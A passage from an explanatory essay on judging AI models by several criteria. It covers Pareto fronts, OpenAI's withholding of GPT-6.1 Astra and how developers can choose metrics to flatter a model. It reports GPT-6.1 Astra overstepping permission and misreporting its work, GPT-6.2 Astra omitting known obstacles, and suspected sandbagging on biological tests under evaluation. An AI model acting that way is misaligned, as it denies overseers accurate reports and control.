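| Helping to improve AI systems | High | Below High |

An average of the three rows would be meaningless, because safeguards against hacking do not protect against biological weapons. The levels are coarse, though. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test with recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 50.5% for Sol and 31.5% for the older GPT-6 Astra. All three are at the Critical level, so a reader who sees only the levels would miss the increase.

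Reviewers should also hesitate to treat each danger as one number, because evaluators can disagree about it. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, describes one such disagreement. OpenAI's own biological tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while of the outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found some improvements and some declines. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi suspects that it held back on some of the biological tests, but this is an inference, not a finding by OpenAI. Underestimating a danger is more harmful than overestimating it, so using the highest credible estimate is safer than averaging the evaluators' results.

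GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't dominate GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on risky cyber requests. According to Infobae, it acknowledged that this limits some legitimate security research and makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber tasks. This acknowledgement is a good public record of a trade-off because it includes what the decision gave up and who is worse off.

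### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe.

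Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a direct conflict between two of the criteria, since a model can avoid the laziness of stopping at every obstacle, but if it never stops, it may exceed its authority. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain says GPT-6.1 Astra is less lazy than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work.

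| Criterion | Better model |
|---|---|
| Finishing difficult tasks alone | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Writing | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Avoiding laziness | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Honesty about its work | Predecessor |
| Staying within its authority | Predecessor |

A majority vote among these criteria would have favoured release by three to two. Neither model dominates the other. OpenAI's decision would make sense under a minimum level for alignment, strict priority for alignment, or a weighted sum with very heavy weights on the last two rows.

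The next release helps to tell these apart. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting its work. Under strict priority for honest reporting, that decline should have stopped the release, however small. A minimum level or a weighted sum can allow a model that is slightly worse than its predecessor. Jain's talk of a "bar" suggests a minimum level.

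Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met a threshold that its predecessor missed or OpenAI lowered the threshold. In the statements that CBS News and Mint quote, Jain names the criteria but gives no scores or threshold. A threshold published in advance would settle the question.

Other pressures may have contributed. OpenAI had recently paused training of its most capable models after a series of incidents with its agents, and politicians were paying attention. But the announcement came one day before the company's developer conference, where it has often launched new products, so holding the model back probably had a downside for the company. The case is reasonable evidence that poor alignment results can stop a release even when capability has improved. It is evidence only about public releases, and many of that year's incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to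 release.

### Gaming the choice of criteria

A developer can get an output labeled "Pareto-optimal" by choosing what to measure, so the label is weaker praise than it sounds. Adding a criterion removes an output from the front only if another output has exactly the same score on every old criterion and a better score on the new one. If the other output were at least as good on every old criterion and better on any of them, it would already have dominated the first.

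Adding a criterion can put more responses on the front, however. R5 is the only one of the five responses that isn't on the front. If it is the shortest, adding brevity as a criterion puts it there, although its safety, accuracy and usefulness haven't changed.

New criteria can put a weak model on the Pareto front even if they weren't chosen to favour it. Suppose one of 20 models is worse than all the others on every agreed criterion, and its developer adds new criteria that are independent of one another and produce no ties. The model then reaches the front unless a rival beats it on all the new criteria. Its chance of reaching the front is 5% with one new criterion, 36% with three and 71% with five. A developer who can look at the results before choosing the criteria has a much easier task. With 50 independent measures to choose from, there is a 92% chance that the model is best on at least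 one, and adding that one is enough to put it on the front.

Leaving criteria out can instead turn incomparable rivals into dominated ones. If R1's developer doesn't report accuracy, R1 beats R2 on both remaining criteria, by 9 to 6 and 6 to 3, and also dominates R4 and R5. The developer could then truthfully advertise that R1 dominates three of its four rivals on safety and usefulness, without mentioning its accuracy score of 3. Leaving a strong rival out of the comparison has a similar effect.

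Flexible guidance makes it easier for developers to choose tests on which their models do well. NIST observes that the seven characteristics rarely all apply in every setting and leaves the metrics to human judgement, which is sensible, since a hospital and a bank need different tests. The European Commission's Code gives developers less freedom. They must assess specified risks whether or not they expect good results, and follow a structured process to identify others. They must also include open-ended testing, which can reveal problems that no existing criterion covers, and give independent evaluators access to their models after release.

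When a developer claims that a model is Pareto optimal, a reviewer can ask for the complete score table, including any measures the developer tried and dropped, and ask when it chose the criteria. She should also ask how many of the compared models are on the Pareto front, because if 19 out of 20 are, being on it hardly distinguishes a model from the others.

She can then recalculate the front with one criterion left out at a time.

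| Criterion left out | Front |
|---|---|
| None | R1, R2, R3, R4 |
| Safety | R2, R3 |
| Accuracy | R1, R3 |
| Usefulness | R1, R2 |

If a reviewer drops one criterion at a time, R1, R2 and R3 each stay on the front in two of the three cases, while R4 falls off in all three. R4's dependence on every criterion isn't suspicious, because safety, accuracy and usefulness all belong on the list. If a model's place depended on brevity alone, the reviewer would have good reason to ask who added that criterion and when.

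Minimum scores on the core criteria are the strongest protection. A developer can add brevity, politeness and a dozen other measures, but R3 still scores 3 for safety, and a hospital that requires at least 5 will still reject it. This works only if someone other than the developer sets the minimum and controls the safety test.
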